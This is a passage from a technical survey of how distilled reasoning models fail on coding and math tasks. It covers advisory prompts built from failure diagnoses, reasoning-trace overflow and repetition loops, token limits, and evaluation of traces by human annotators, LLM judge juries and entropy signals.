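A correct diagnosis of one program's failure should also help with other programs. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tested this by turning diagnoses of past failures into short instructions for new tasks. "Distilling" in the title means summarizing traces in a prompt and involves no training. They used two distilled models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and two small Gemma 4 models from Google.

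Each model answered every problem once with a trace and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only one of the two answers was correct. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the task, the right answer, both responses and the trace, and it explained why the reasoning had helped or hurt and made a suggestion. GPT-5.4 combined the suggestions into three candidate prompts, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on a separate set of problems.

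In one case, a function checks whether each element of a list is less than 0, but the list contains text, so Python raises an error. The explanation was that the model had identified the incompatible types through reasoning. The resulting advice was to check the types of the actual values and look for the first operation that can fail. With this advice, the model correctly predicted the error for a new input, a list containing an empty string.

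The table shows the percentage of new problems that the models solved without a trace, before and after the researchers added the advice. The last column gives the average change in percentage points when a model received advice based on another model's cases.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B | Advice from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 39.6 → 41.9 | 42.6 → 45.9 | 52.5 → 56.9 | 63.7 → 68.5 | +2.7 |
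| Predicting errors | 44.7 → 56.2 | 56.5 → 63.9 | 61.8 → 64.5 | 71.5 → 73.9 | +4.4 |
| Finding an input for a given output | 59.6 → 61.6 | 56.9 → 64.8 | 60.8 → 63.5 | 89.0 → 90.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting output | 72.0 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 89.8 → 89.8 | −0.7 |

With the model's own advice, results improved in 15 of the 16 combinations, by 3.5 points on average. When the models did write a trace, the advice helped less, by 1.6 points on average, and some results for writing programs got worse. This smaller gain is the relevant one for someone who uses a distilled model with its trace.

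The traces did improve the advice somewhat. Faisal and colleagues repeated the process without the traces, giving GPT-5.4-mini only the two answers and the solution. The resulting prompts were 2.9 points less effective on average, although the difference was statistically significant in only five of the 16 combinations.

This comparison matters because much of the advice is generic. Of the 80 prompts the researchers selected, 56 percent include instructions to track changing values, 48 percent to work through examples, and 31 percent to check edge cases. Nobody verified the individual diagnoses, so useful advice could have come from a wrong explanation. The advice also made the models write longer answers in most cases, and the extra working probably explains some of the improvement.

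Very specific lessons can lead a model to write wrong code. The researchers compared their method with GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt based on a model's mistakes. The two methods performed equally well on average, but GEPA's instructions were about twelve times as long and sometimes included solutions to earlier problems. In one new problem, the task is to count the texts a person could have meant to type, given that they may have held down a single key for too long. For "aaaa", the answer is 4. Given GEPA's instructions, which recommended a particular algorithm for similar-sounding problems, Qwen3-4B wrote a program that returned 5. Given the shorter advice to derive a counting rule and test it on a difficult example, it wrote a program that passed all the tests. The model was run only once with each prompt, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

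Advice from another model worked for writing programs and predicting errors but not for the other two tasks. Faisal and colleagues found no support for the explanation that such advice helps because the two models fail on the same problems. The advice repaired 21 percent of the shared failures, but 47 percent of the failures on problems the other model had solved. For writing programs, the figures were 13 and 49 percent.

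Shared failures are probably concentrated among the hardest problems, as Faisal and colleagues point out. Problems that only one model fails are also more likely to be solved on a second attempt, with or without advice, and the repair rates don't separate this from the effect of the prompt. Two models can fail on the same input for different reasons. When a student and its teacher both return the wrong result for `[5, 5, 3]`, for example, one model's trace may never mention duplicates, while the other's may include a step to remove them that its code leaves out. An analyst would need to go through the four steps separately for each model.

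## Traces that run out before the code is written

All four steps of a diagnosis start from a program that fails a test, but sometimes a model never writes one. It is still reasoning when it reaches the limit on its output, and the software stops it there. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, call this reasoning-trace overflow. If $B$ is the output budget in tokens, $y_r$ the trace and $y_a$ the answer, a run overflows when

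$$|y_r|=B\quad\text{and}\quad|y_a|=0.$$

The researchers count a run as overflow if it reaches the budget without a closing think tag. They don't search the unfinished trace for code, even though it may contain a complete draft. A trace that uses most of the budget but ends in time doesn't count as overflow.

The test suite gets an empty answer from such a run, and an empty answer fails just as a wrong program does. If $o$ is the share of runs that overflow and $c$ is the share of correct programs among the rest, then

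$$\text{pass@1}=(1-o)\,c.$$

A model that always answers and is right 40 percent of the time gets the same score as a model that runs out of tokens before writing any code in half of its runs and is right in 80 percent of the others. But five out of six of the second model's failures leave no program to debug.

### Seven models, five of them distilled

Twist and colleagues gave seven open-weight models a budget of 32,000 tokens on six sets of coding tasks. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and collected one response per task.

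| Model | Training | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |
| OpenReason-7B (NVIDIA) | 5 million responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes |
| CodeReason-7B (NVIDIA) | 1.165 million samples from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Four stages, including RL | No |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | Not described in the study | Unclear |

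The study does not explain how NVIDIA trained its two models, but NVIDIA's model cards do. According to *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, NVIDIA trained OpenReason-7B from Qwen2.5-7B using only supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics, programming and science questions. According to *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-7B Overview*, CodeReason-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained only on contest problems. CodeReason-7B is the successor to the 7B student that Ahmad and colleagues trained.

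These details weaken two of the study's comparisons. Twist and colleagues treat the two NVIDIA models as a test of specialising in code, but the models also differ in starting point and amount of training data. They also treat the three Qwen3 models as a controlled comparison of sizes. Overflow became much rarer as model size increased from 8B to 14B to 32B, but the 32B model is the only one that isn't distilled, so only the step from 8B to 14B compares models with similar training.

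### Hard problems and short answers

Overflow was generally rare on EvalPlus, a collection of short, self-contained functions, although OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7 percent of those tasks. Overflow was much more common on contest problems from LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. Rates were generally lower on BigCodeBench's library tasks than on the contest problems, which suggests that task difficulty matters more than unfamiliar libraries. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of all runs overflowed.

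Qwen3-8B overflowed in an average of 21.4 percent of runs across the six task sets. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and CodeReason-7B had the highest rates, which stayed above 34 and 45 percent respectively even with the most effective prompt tested. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved about 29 percent of tasks, so at least 34 of its roughly 71 failures per hundred tasks, or nearly half, were overflows. Those failures can't be classified by type of bug because the runs ended before the model wrote any code.

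Contest problems tend to need longer programs as well as more thought, so the length of the code might be the cause. The other two task sets test this by asking for a single value instead of a program. Both come from CRUXEval, a benchmark built on short Python functions. In CRUX-Output, the model gets a function and an input and predicts the output. In CRUX-Input, it gets a function and an output and must find an input that produces it.

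Most models rarely overflowed on CRUX-Output. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and both NVIDIA models often overflowed on CRUX-Input, although its answers are just as short, so planning a long program cannot be the only cause of overflow. The difference is probably that a model can predict an output by following the code line by line, but has to search for an input. For a correct `second_largest`, the input `[5, 5, 3]` has only one right output, but infinitely many inputs produce 3, and it is not clear from the function which to try first.

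### Detecting a loop

Many overflowed traces end by repeating one passage over and over. To find these loops, Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of a trace and look for their nearest earlier occurrence. The distance between the two occurrences is the suspected length of one cycle. A program then follows the repetition backwards until it breaks off. The trace counts as looping only if the repeated part covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. A 500-character paragraph has to appear four times in a row to qualify, and a 900-character one three times.

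By this definition, 94 percent of the overflowed runs contained a loop. For most models the figure was between 85 and 100 percent, and for OLMo 3 Think 7B it was 62 percent. Of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, only 1 percent contained a loop.

The method partly explains that contrast. The detector starts from the end of the trace, so it misses cases where a model repeats itself for several pages, then stops repeating and finishes. It also misses loops in which the wording changes. Still, the 94 percent figure shows that most overflowed runs were making no progress when the software stopped them, so a larger budget would probably have produced more repetition.

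Among all runs that used more than half of the budget on reasoning, 78 percent contained a loop. Given loop rates of 94 percent for runs that overflowed and 1 percent for those that did not, this implies that about 83 percent of these long runs overflowed, since $0.83\times94+0.17\times1\approx78$. Pooled over all models and tasks, a trace that passed 16,000 tokens therefore had roughly a one in six chance of reaching an answer.

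### Why students repeat themselves

A student trained only on finished traces, as Ahmad and colleagues' students were, is unlikely to learn endless loops directly from its training data. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, compared several students with their teachers on AIME mathematics problems. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive pieces of text appeared in it at least 20 times. This definition also includes loops the model later escapes.

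With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. At low temperature, DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen-based student looped in 76 percent of its responses and the 32B student in 37 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

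One such error arises when the right next step is hard to recognise. Suppose the teacher at some point repeats an earlier fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the right next step. The student learns when to repeat, but it cannot distinguish the right step from the other possible steps, of which there are $n$ in total. Its training loss is then lowest when it gives probability $p$ to the repetition and $(1-p)/n$ to each step. With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the repetition gets 0.30 and each step gets 0.14. A student that always picks the most probable option therefore repeats the fact, and may do so again the next time, although the teacher usually moves on. Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a path-finding task with these values, and the models looped at low temperature.

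Repetition also feeds itself, because a model becomes more confident in continuing a passage each time it has repeated it.

In one of their examples, OpenThinker3-1.5B has to arrange twelve letters in pairs and gets stuck restating how to write a pair. The researchers gave its teacher, QwQ-32B, the trace up to just before the final loop. QwQ-32B continued from there using greedy decoding and made substantial progress without getting stuck, so the text itself did not make a loop inevitable. An analyst with access to the teacher could run the same test on a coding trace.

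Another trace looks similar but runs out for a different reason. The task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student makes a mistake with the rule for divisibility by 11, reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake. An analyst can find and correct this mistake, as in a trace that ends normally.

### The effect of greedy decoding

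Twist and colleagues measured the overflow rates with greedy decoding to reduce random variation, but at least one of the developers advises against this setting. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 models "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and says that this also applies to benchmarking. NVIDIA repeats the advice on its page for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could change how often models loop.

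Higher temperatures would probably lower the rates considerably. In the AIME experiments, looping largely disappeared as the temperature rose. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 on easier programming tasks, and cutting each trace once it became repetitive removed only 2 to 6 percent of the text on average. Their models were also larger than most in the overflow study, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

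Some traces would still overflow. In the example with five possible steps, a student that samples from its probabilities repeats itself only 30 percent of the time, but it picks the right step only 14 percent of the time, so it often takes a different wrong step instead. A trace can use up its budget without looping, and the OpenThinker3 students wrote much longer responses than their teacher even at high temperatures.

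### Asking for less reasoning

Twist and colleagues tried several instructions for keeping traces short. The most successful was to briefly consider the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices instead of reasoning step by step. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's overflow rate fell from 21.4 to 3.6 percent, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Pass@1 stayed level while the share of runs that produced an answer rose from 78.6 to 96.4 percent, so the share of those answers that were correct must have fallen by nearly a fifth. Either most of the additional answers were wrong, or the shorter reasoning caused some programs to fail that would otherwise have passed.

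The same prompts did little for the models that overflowed most, and every prompt increased OpenReason-7B's overflow rate. Qwen3-32B already rarely overflowed, and it lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy when the prompt asked for brief reasoning or for the short list of considerations. An instruction to use at most 8,000 tokens largely preserved its accuracy, but most models did not follow the limit. Only OLMo 3 Think 7B stayed within it much more often than before, as its share of traces over 8,000 tokens fell from 36 to 22 percent.

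### Forcing an answer

A more reliable remedy is for the software to end the trace at a set length, much as in the Qwen team's method. Twist and colleagues tested limits from 0 (no trace) to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000.

For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. With a moderate limit on reasoning tokens, CodeReason-7B's average pass@1 was almost 20 points higher than with no limit. Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and OLMo 3 Think 7B also improved.

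These results suggest that in many overflowed runs, the model could already have written a working program but failed to stop reasoning. This doesn't explain every overflow. CodeReason-7B overflowed in more than 45 percent of runs, so unless the limit also spoiled many programs that would have passed, fewer than half of the overflowed runs turned into correct answers. In the rest, the model probably looped because it could not solve the problem.

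OpenReason-7B did best on average with no trace. This is odd, because the model was trained on five million reasoning responses and its model card reports 63.3 percent on LiveCodeBench. NVIDIA allowed it up to 64,000 tokens and averaged over 64 attempts, which only makes sense with random sampling. The poor results with a trace may therefore reflect greedy decoding more than the value of the model's reasoning. On the harder programming problems, though, the model generally did better with a higher token limit.

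An analyst can use the same method on a single overflowed run by cutting the trace just before the loop begins, inserting the closing tag, and having the model write several programs. For comparison, the model also writes programs with no trace.

- If the programs pass only with the shortened trace, the reasoning contained what the model needed, and the cause of failure was that it did not stop.
- If they pass equally often without it, the model did not need the trace for this task.
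- If they fail either way, ending the trace was not enough, and the failing programs give the analyst something to test.

### What the extra tokens cost

Limiting the trace also makes the output much shorter. With each model's best limit, average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from about 20,000 to 13,000 for CodeReason-7B. Twist and colleagues also divided the total tokens a model generated by the number of tasks it solved. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this fell from about 300,000 tokens per solved task to 61,000.

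The first of these figures is an average of six ratios, one for each task set, which is why it is higher than the roughly 52,000 tokens per correct answer that 15,000 tokens per task and 29 percent accuracy would give. A set in which the model solves very few problems can greatly raise this average. If the model writes 25,000 tokens for each of the 165 CodeContests problems and solves three, it uses 1.4 million tokens per correct answer. If it solves ten, it uses about 410,000. The fivefold saving may therefore depend heavily on a few additional solutions to hard problems.

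The researchers also chose the best of eight limits for each model using the same tasks on which they report its results, and they describe those results as an upper bound. This hardly matters for a gain of almost 20 points, but the slight improvements of the larger Qwen3 models could be due to chance variation among the eight results. A developer would have to choose the limit on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another.

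Switching traces off reduces token use even more, and it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens per correct answer from about 32,000 to 8,100. On EvalPlus and BigCodeBench, models often did about as well without a trace, partly because they always reached the answer. The earlier comparison on MATH-500 could not show this advantage because it left out unfinished runs. On harder tasks, models can solve far fewer problems without a trace. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with a trace on LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher on CodeContests. On the two CRUXEval tasks, traces raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 34 points on average.

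Huang and colleagues sampled five responses per task from Qwen3-32B and found much smaller gains. BugsInPy, the third task set in this table, consists of real bugs from open-source Python projects.

| Task set | Without trace (%) | With trace (%) | Median trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1 | 76.5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1 | 69.5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3,469 |

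The gain on MBPP Pro was not statistically significant. Models with longer traces did not consistently get better results either. On HumanEval Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote a median of about 800 to 900 fewer tokens than Qwen3-32B, but all three solved between 76 and 77 percent of the tasks.

### Whether the later part of a trace helps

A trace can also continue long after the model has found a solution. In one run, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. The trace included the finished function, followed by another 211 tokens of reasoning.

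Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write programs from shortened traces, and none of the fixed cuts caused a statistically significant loss. But they corrected for 180 comparisons, which makes a loss of a few points hard to detect, and their averages show a pattern. The next table gives the percentage of HumanEval Pro tasks solved, averaged separately over the two R1 students and the two non-distilled models.

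| Part of the trace kept | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| First quarter | 75.2 | 72.2 |
| First half | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| First three quarters | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| All | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The second half of the students' traces added less than one point, while the second half of the other models' traces added about three. With 164 tasks, three points is about five programs, so the difference may be due to chance. On MBPP Pro, even with the students' complete traces, the solve rate was 67.7 percent, slightly lower than without a trace.

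The later part of a trace also seems to be more useful on harder tasks. On the short CRUXEval questions, the Qwen3 models got most of the benefit of reasoning from the first few thousand tokens. On contest problems, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and the two NVIDIA models often kept improving as the token limit rose. A limit that prevents overflow on easy tasks may therefore cut off useful reasoning on hard ones.

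## What traces add to final-answer evaluation

A test suite gives the same failing score to a run that used up its budget inside the trace and to a program that contradicts a sound trace. These scores are enough to measure how often a model fails. Trace evaluation can also distinguish between such failures, because it checks the reasoning itself, using people, ordinary programs or LLM judges. How much it adds depends on how often a good trace comes with a bad answer, or a bad trace with a good answer, and on how many mistakes the checkers find.

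### Four combinations of trace and program

A program can pass its tests even when the reasoning trace before it is flawed, or fail them when the trace is sound. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often sound and flawed traces came before passing and failing programs. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each attempted 230 Python tasks from CoderEval and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source projects. People with programming experience then judged the reasoning behind the 1,023 programs.

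| | Program passes | Program fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

Final-answer evaluation alone gives only the bottom row of the table, and trace evaluation alone gives only the last column. Finding the 56 programs that failed after sound reasoning, or the 25 that worked despite flawed reasoning, requires both evaluations. The table still doesn't show whether any trace is faithful, since sound reasoning can leave out what drove the answer.

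The 25 programs that worked despite flawed reasoning are 11.9 percent of the working programs but only 3.2 percent of those with flawed reasoning. The paper reports that 18.5 percent of sound traces led to a failing program, but its own counts give 56 of 241, or 23.2 percent. The failure rate was much lower on CoderEval, where 12 of 182 sound traces led to a failing program (7 percent), than on the SWE-bench tasks, where 44 of 59 did (75 percent). A new feature often requires coordinated changes in several files, so there are many places to make a mistake even with a good plan. Over both benchmarks, 77 percent of sound traces led to a working program, far more than the 28 percent that Bhambri and colleagues reported for small question-answering models.

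The two verdicts in the table agree for 92 percent of the programs, but they are not independent. When the annotators examined a failed program, they could see the error messages and a reference solution. On CoderEval, they rated the reasoning as sound for all 70 of DeepSeek-R1's working programs and as flawed for all 160 failing ones. This perfect match suggests that the test results influenced the ratings, in which case the study undercounts failures that followed sound reasoning. Yin and colleagues' validity labels also suggest that such failures occur.

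None of the three models is distilled. All date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems. o1's raw trace is hidden, so the annotators must have read a summary or an explanation instead.

### Why the reasoning was poor

Zhang and colleagues attribute 53.6 percent of the problems with the reasoning to the prompt and 40.1 percent to the model. In one task, the program has to check whether a particular optimization module is available, but the prompt doesn't name the module. The model used a placeholder name, and the program failed. Another task is to remove a trailing path separator from each string in a list. The prompt doesn't specify how to handle two in a row, and the model removed both, although the tests apparently required removing only one.

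Calling this flawed reasoning seems harsh, because the model could only guess. But for failure analysis, it is useful to know that better instructions might fix over half of the problems. The prompt alone can reveal a gap in the instructions, but the trace also shows how the model dealt with it, such as whether it noticed that the module's name was missing.

Of the problems that originated in the model, 59.7 percent were failures to recognise unstated requirements, such as boundary cases, and 35.8 percent were misunderstandings of stated ones. The distinction is not always clear. In the example of an unstated requirement, the model's plan includes writing a file but not creating the folder for it, although the prompt includes an instruction to create any containing directories as needed.

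### Flawed steps behind correct answers

When a program passes its tests, an analyst has little reason to read the trace, so errors behind correct answers are easy to miss. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finding such errors in solutions to engineering problems. Its 150 templates are short Python programs that choose realistic numbers, write a problem, and calculate the answer and every intermediate value. A checker then searches a model's solution for these values and recalculates each line of arithmetic that it can parse.

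The five leading models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. On a scale from 0 to 1, their final answers scored between 0.969 and 0.988 overall, and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the hardest templates. Their written solutions differed more. The arithmetic check flagged a line in 0.6 percent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and in 14.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's. Part of this gap is because Claude Sonnet 5 writes out more calculations to check.

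To find out how many errors the checks miss, Gull and colleagues had engineering experts label every step in 300 solutions by five other models, including DeepSeek-R1. In solutions with correct final answers, the arithmetic check and an LLM judge together found only 36% of the steps the experts had marked as wrong.

Most of the missed errors were probably harmless, since 175 of the 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips. More serious errors were too rare to test, so the researchers added one to each of 60 good solutions by misstating a rule or formula without changing any numbers. The automatic checks that don't use a language model flagged none of these errors, and none of the four LLM judges caught more than about a third.

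The checks can also point to the wrong line in a failed solution. One problem asks for the viscosity of a gas and supplies the formula

$$\mu=\frac{2.6693\times10^{-6}\sqrt{MT}}{\sigma^2\,\Omega},$$

with the molar mass $M$ in grams per mole and the diameter $\sigma$ in ångströms. The correct result is $2.139\times10^{-5}$ pascal-seconds, but Qwen3-235B answered $6.762\times10^{-5}$. The arithmetic check flagged the last division, where the printed numbers give $6.763\times10^{13}$. The model had apparently kept the leading digits and written a more plausible exponent.

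The printed values show that the error occurred earlier. They fit only if the model converted $M$ to kilograms and $\sigma$ to metres, which makes the formula's constant wrong. The search for intermediate values counted the product $MT$ as correct because it accepts numbers that differ by a factor of 1,000, in case a solution uses other units. An analyst who trusted the flag would look for a division error and miss the unit conversion.

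These checks apply to the solution that a model presents, not to the separate reasoning trace, which is longer and less orderly. The eleven models that the researchers compared do not include the distilled models from the earlier sections. The figure of 0.36 may well be optimistic for a student model's raw traces.

### Several judges for one trace

An LLM judge can read prose that an arithmetic checker can't, but it overlooks errors too. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Amazon, combines several judges. Software divides the trace into numbered steps. Each judge then reads the problem, the trace and the answer, and independently lists the defects it finds, with step numbers, an explanation, a quotation and a severity rating.

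For example, a trace for one olympiad problem includes the claim that all roots of a certain polynomial, except 1, have absolute value below 1. The judge points out that for $k=2$ the polynomial is $(r-1)(r+2)$, which has −2 as a root, and that the rest of the argument depends on the false claim.

The system can combine the lists in two ways. In consolidation, one model rereads everything, checks the judges' findings and writes a final list. In deliberation, the judges take turns debating the findings. Another model moderates without seeing the problem or the trace, so that its own assessment is less likely to steer the debate.

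Wang and colleagues validated the system on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, and on DeltaBench, which has about 1,200 long traces from mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. People had marked the wrong steps in both. The score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall $R$ (the share of wrong steps that the judge flags) and specificity $S$ (the share of good steps that it leaves alone):

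$$F_{\text{bal}}=\frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

| Judge | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three runs | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, with deliberation | 82.3 | 61.5 |

Flagging steps by coin toss would score about 50, so even the best results on DeltaBench's long traces are modest. The scores also measure only whether a judge locates a defect. A judge that flags the right step but explains the defect wrongly still gets full credit, although its answer would be of little use to someone looking for a cause.

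Majority voting worked badly because the judges rarely picked the same steps. Pooling all their findings produced most of the improvement, and deliberation beat pooling in only four of six juries. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judges more chances to find an error. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b did about as well as juries of different models, so it seems that another run can catch many of the errors a single run misses.

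Adding judges can't correct an error that all of them make, and there are signs of such errors. In a jury of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, each judge must have found more than half of the wrong steps on its own to score as high as it did. If their misses were independent, together they would have found about 94 percent. The jury's final verdict included only 78 percent, so either the judges tended to miss the same steps or the deliberation discarded correct findings.

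The planted errors in Gull and colleagues' study give firmer evidence. Each judge missed about two thirds or more of the 60 misstated rules, so any two judges must have missed at least about a third of the rules in common. Using judges from other developers hardly helped. In a separate comparison, one judge-based score's agreement with the experts was 0.379 with two judges from the same families as the models that wrote the solutions, and 0.378 with three judges from outside those families.

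The results for code are even worse. Zhang and colleagues had three models debate whether a piece of reasoning was faulty. They report that the debate detected 42.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's flawed CoderEval traces, compared with 8.75 percent when DeepSeek-R1 judged alone. They give the debate's precision as 12.5 percent, but this can't be precision in the usual sense. At that precision, catching 68 of the 160 flawed traces would mean flagging 544 traces, and there were only 230. Since 12.5 percent of 160 is exactly 20, the figure may be the share of flawed traces for which the debate also identified the right problem.

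A judge's explanation can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super solve 30 AIME problems 64 times each, and a jury of four other models reported defects in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers. The jury also reported defects in 505 of the 1,536 traces with right answers, but nobody checked how many of those were real. Nemotron then retried the problem from each of the 877 flagged traces. It answered 71.2 percent correctly when told only which steps the jury considered faulty, and 76.2 percent when also given the jury's explanations and severity ratings, which suggests that the explanations helped.

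### Entropy along the trace

Another approach predicts whether an answer is correct without judging any of the statements in the trace. It measures how far the model's possible answers agree as the trace goes on. After each step $k$, the researcher lets the model continue briefly several times and notes the answers. If $p_k(a)$ is the share of continuations that give the answer $a$, the entropy is

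$$H_k=-\sum_a p_k(a)\ln p_k(a).$$

The entropy is 0 if all the continuations agree. With five continuations, a split of four to one gives 0.50, three to two gives 0.67, and two, two and one gives 1.05. Each rise in entropy counts as a violation, so a trace with the values 1.05, 0.50, 0.67 and 0 has one violation, even though it settles on one answer in the end.

Zhao had reported that answers were more often correct if the entropy never rose, and that the size of the total drop didn't matter. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the test with four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. The hypotheses and analysis were preregistered, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The table gives the share of traces in which entropy never rose, and how much more accurate these traces were than the others.

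| Model | GSM8K, no violation (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | MATH-500, no violation (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.3 | +9.6 | 14.6 | +27.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | +20.7 | 30.2 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.1 | +21.9 | 15.7 | +21.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.3 | +48.9 | 0.6 | +10.0 |

The yes-or-no flag is practically useless for the distilled model. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 traces had no violation, which is too few to estimate the gap. On MATH-500, the 95 percent interval for the gap is −26 to +78 points.

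Trace length is a likely reason. If each transition between steps had a 40 percent chance of raising the entropy, a trace with two transitions would avoid a violation 36 percent of the time, and a trace with seven would avoid one less than 3 percent of the time.

Correctness still tended to fall as the number of violations rose for all four models, including the distilled one, on both benchmarks, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.34. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 88.8 percent of cases with no violations, 84.2 percent with one, 69.9 percent with two and 47.1 percent with three or more.

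The test was poorly suited to the distilled model, whose measured accuracy on GSM8K was 34 percent, far below its usual level. Cochran attributes this to a 600-token limit that cut off many traces. In a small sample, however, about 87 percent of the model's GSM8K traces finished within that limit. The continuations were limited to only 150 tokens, so some of them probably also ended before reaching an answer.

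The entropy after the last step predicted correctness better than the flag did for every model and benchmark. This result is partly circular because the entropy and the model's counted answer came from the same five continuations. When Cochran instead scored the answer in the trace itself for a sample of Qwen's MATH-500 problems, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. The best of these signals therefore measures agreement at the end of the trace and has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

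A rise in entropy marks a step worth resampling, but it doesn't explain a failure. The model may have just made a mistake, or it may have detected one and become less confident in its answer.

### How often a model fails, and why

| | Final-answer evaluation | Trace evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Running the tests | Expert time or extra model calls for every trace |
| Reproducibility | Usually the same verdict for the same program | Verdicts vary between people and between runs |
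| Hidden errors | Only those that a test triggers | Some, but many go unnoticed |
| Judge bias | No judge, but tests can be incomplete or wrong | Depends on the judge and what it knows about the answer |

Trace evaluation can be inexpensive. The jury of three gpt-oss-120b runs cost $12.35 for the 200 Hard2Verify solutions, compared with $79.13 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, because the smaller model costs much less per token. But those solutions are short, averaging about nine steps, compared with 154 for Nemotron's AIME traces. Zhao's version of the entropy method needs about 1,500 tokens per question, while running a program against its tests needs none.

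People also agree more on answers than on reasoning. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gull and colleagues' experts reached 0.966 for final answers and 0.781 for individual steps. Final-answer scores can still depend on the evaluation setup. GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses at the output limit, and it would move from seventh place to first if these did not count as failures.

A trace is most useful for finding hidden errors when the tests are weak. If the only test for `second_largest` were `[1, 2, 3]`, the faulty program would pass. The list `[5, 5, 3]` appears in the trace, and running the program on it exposes the bug. The analyst gets a new test from the trace without relying on anyone's judgment of the reasoning.

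Gull and colleagues found no sign that judges favour text from their own model family. Leaving out the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score no more than leaving out another judge did. A preference for well-formed arguments may be a bigger concern. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) uses a small classifier to give each sentence of a trace a label, such as claim, evidence or qualification, and then scores how well the labels fit together. The score requires no reference answer and correlates at 0.74 with accuracy across many benchmarks. On AIME problems, however, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received nearly equal scores (0.581 and 0.582), although DeepSeek-R1 answered 92 percent correctly and Claude only 32 percent.

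Final-answer evaluation can cover every task, so it is suited to measuring how often a model fails. Finding out why it fails requires traces, and a sample is usually enough to begin with. Suppose a distilled model fails 400 of 1,000 tasks, a failure rate of 40 percent, give or take 3 points. An analyst reads 50 of the failed traces and finds 20 in which the reasoning is sound but the program contradicts it. This mismatch then accounts for about 40 percent of the failures, give or take 14 points. The estimate is rough, but precise enough to decide whether to look first at the reasoning or at the step from trace to code.

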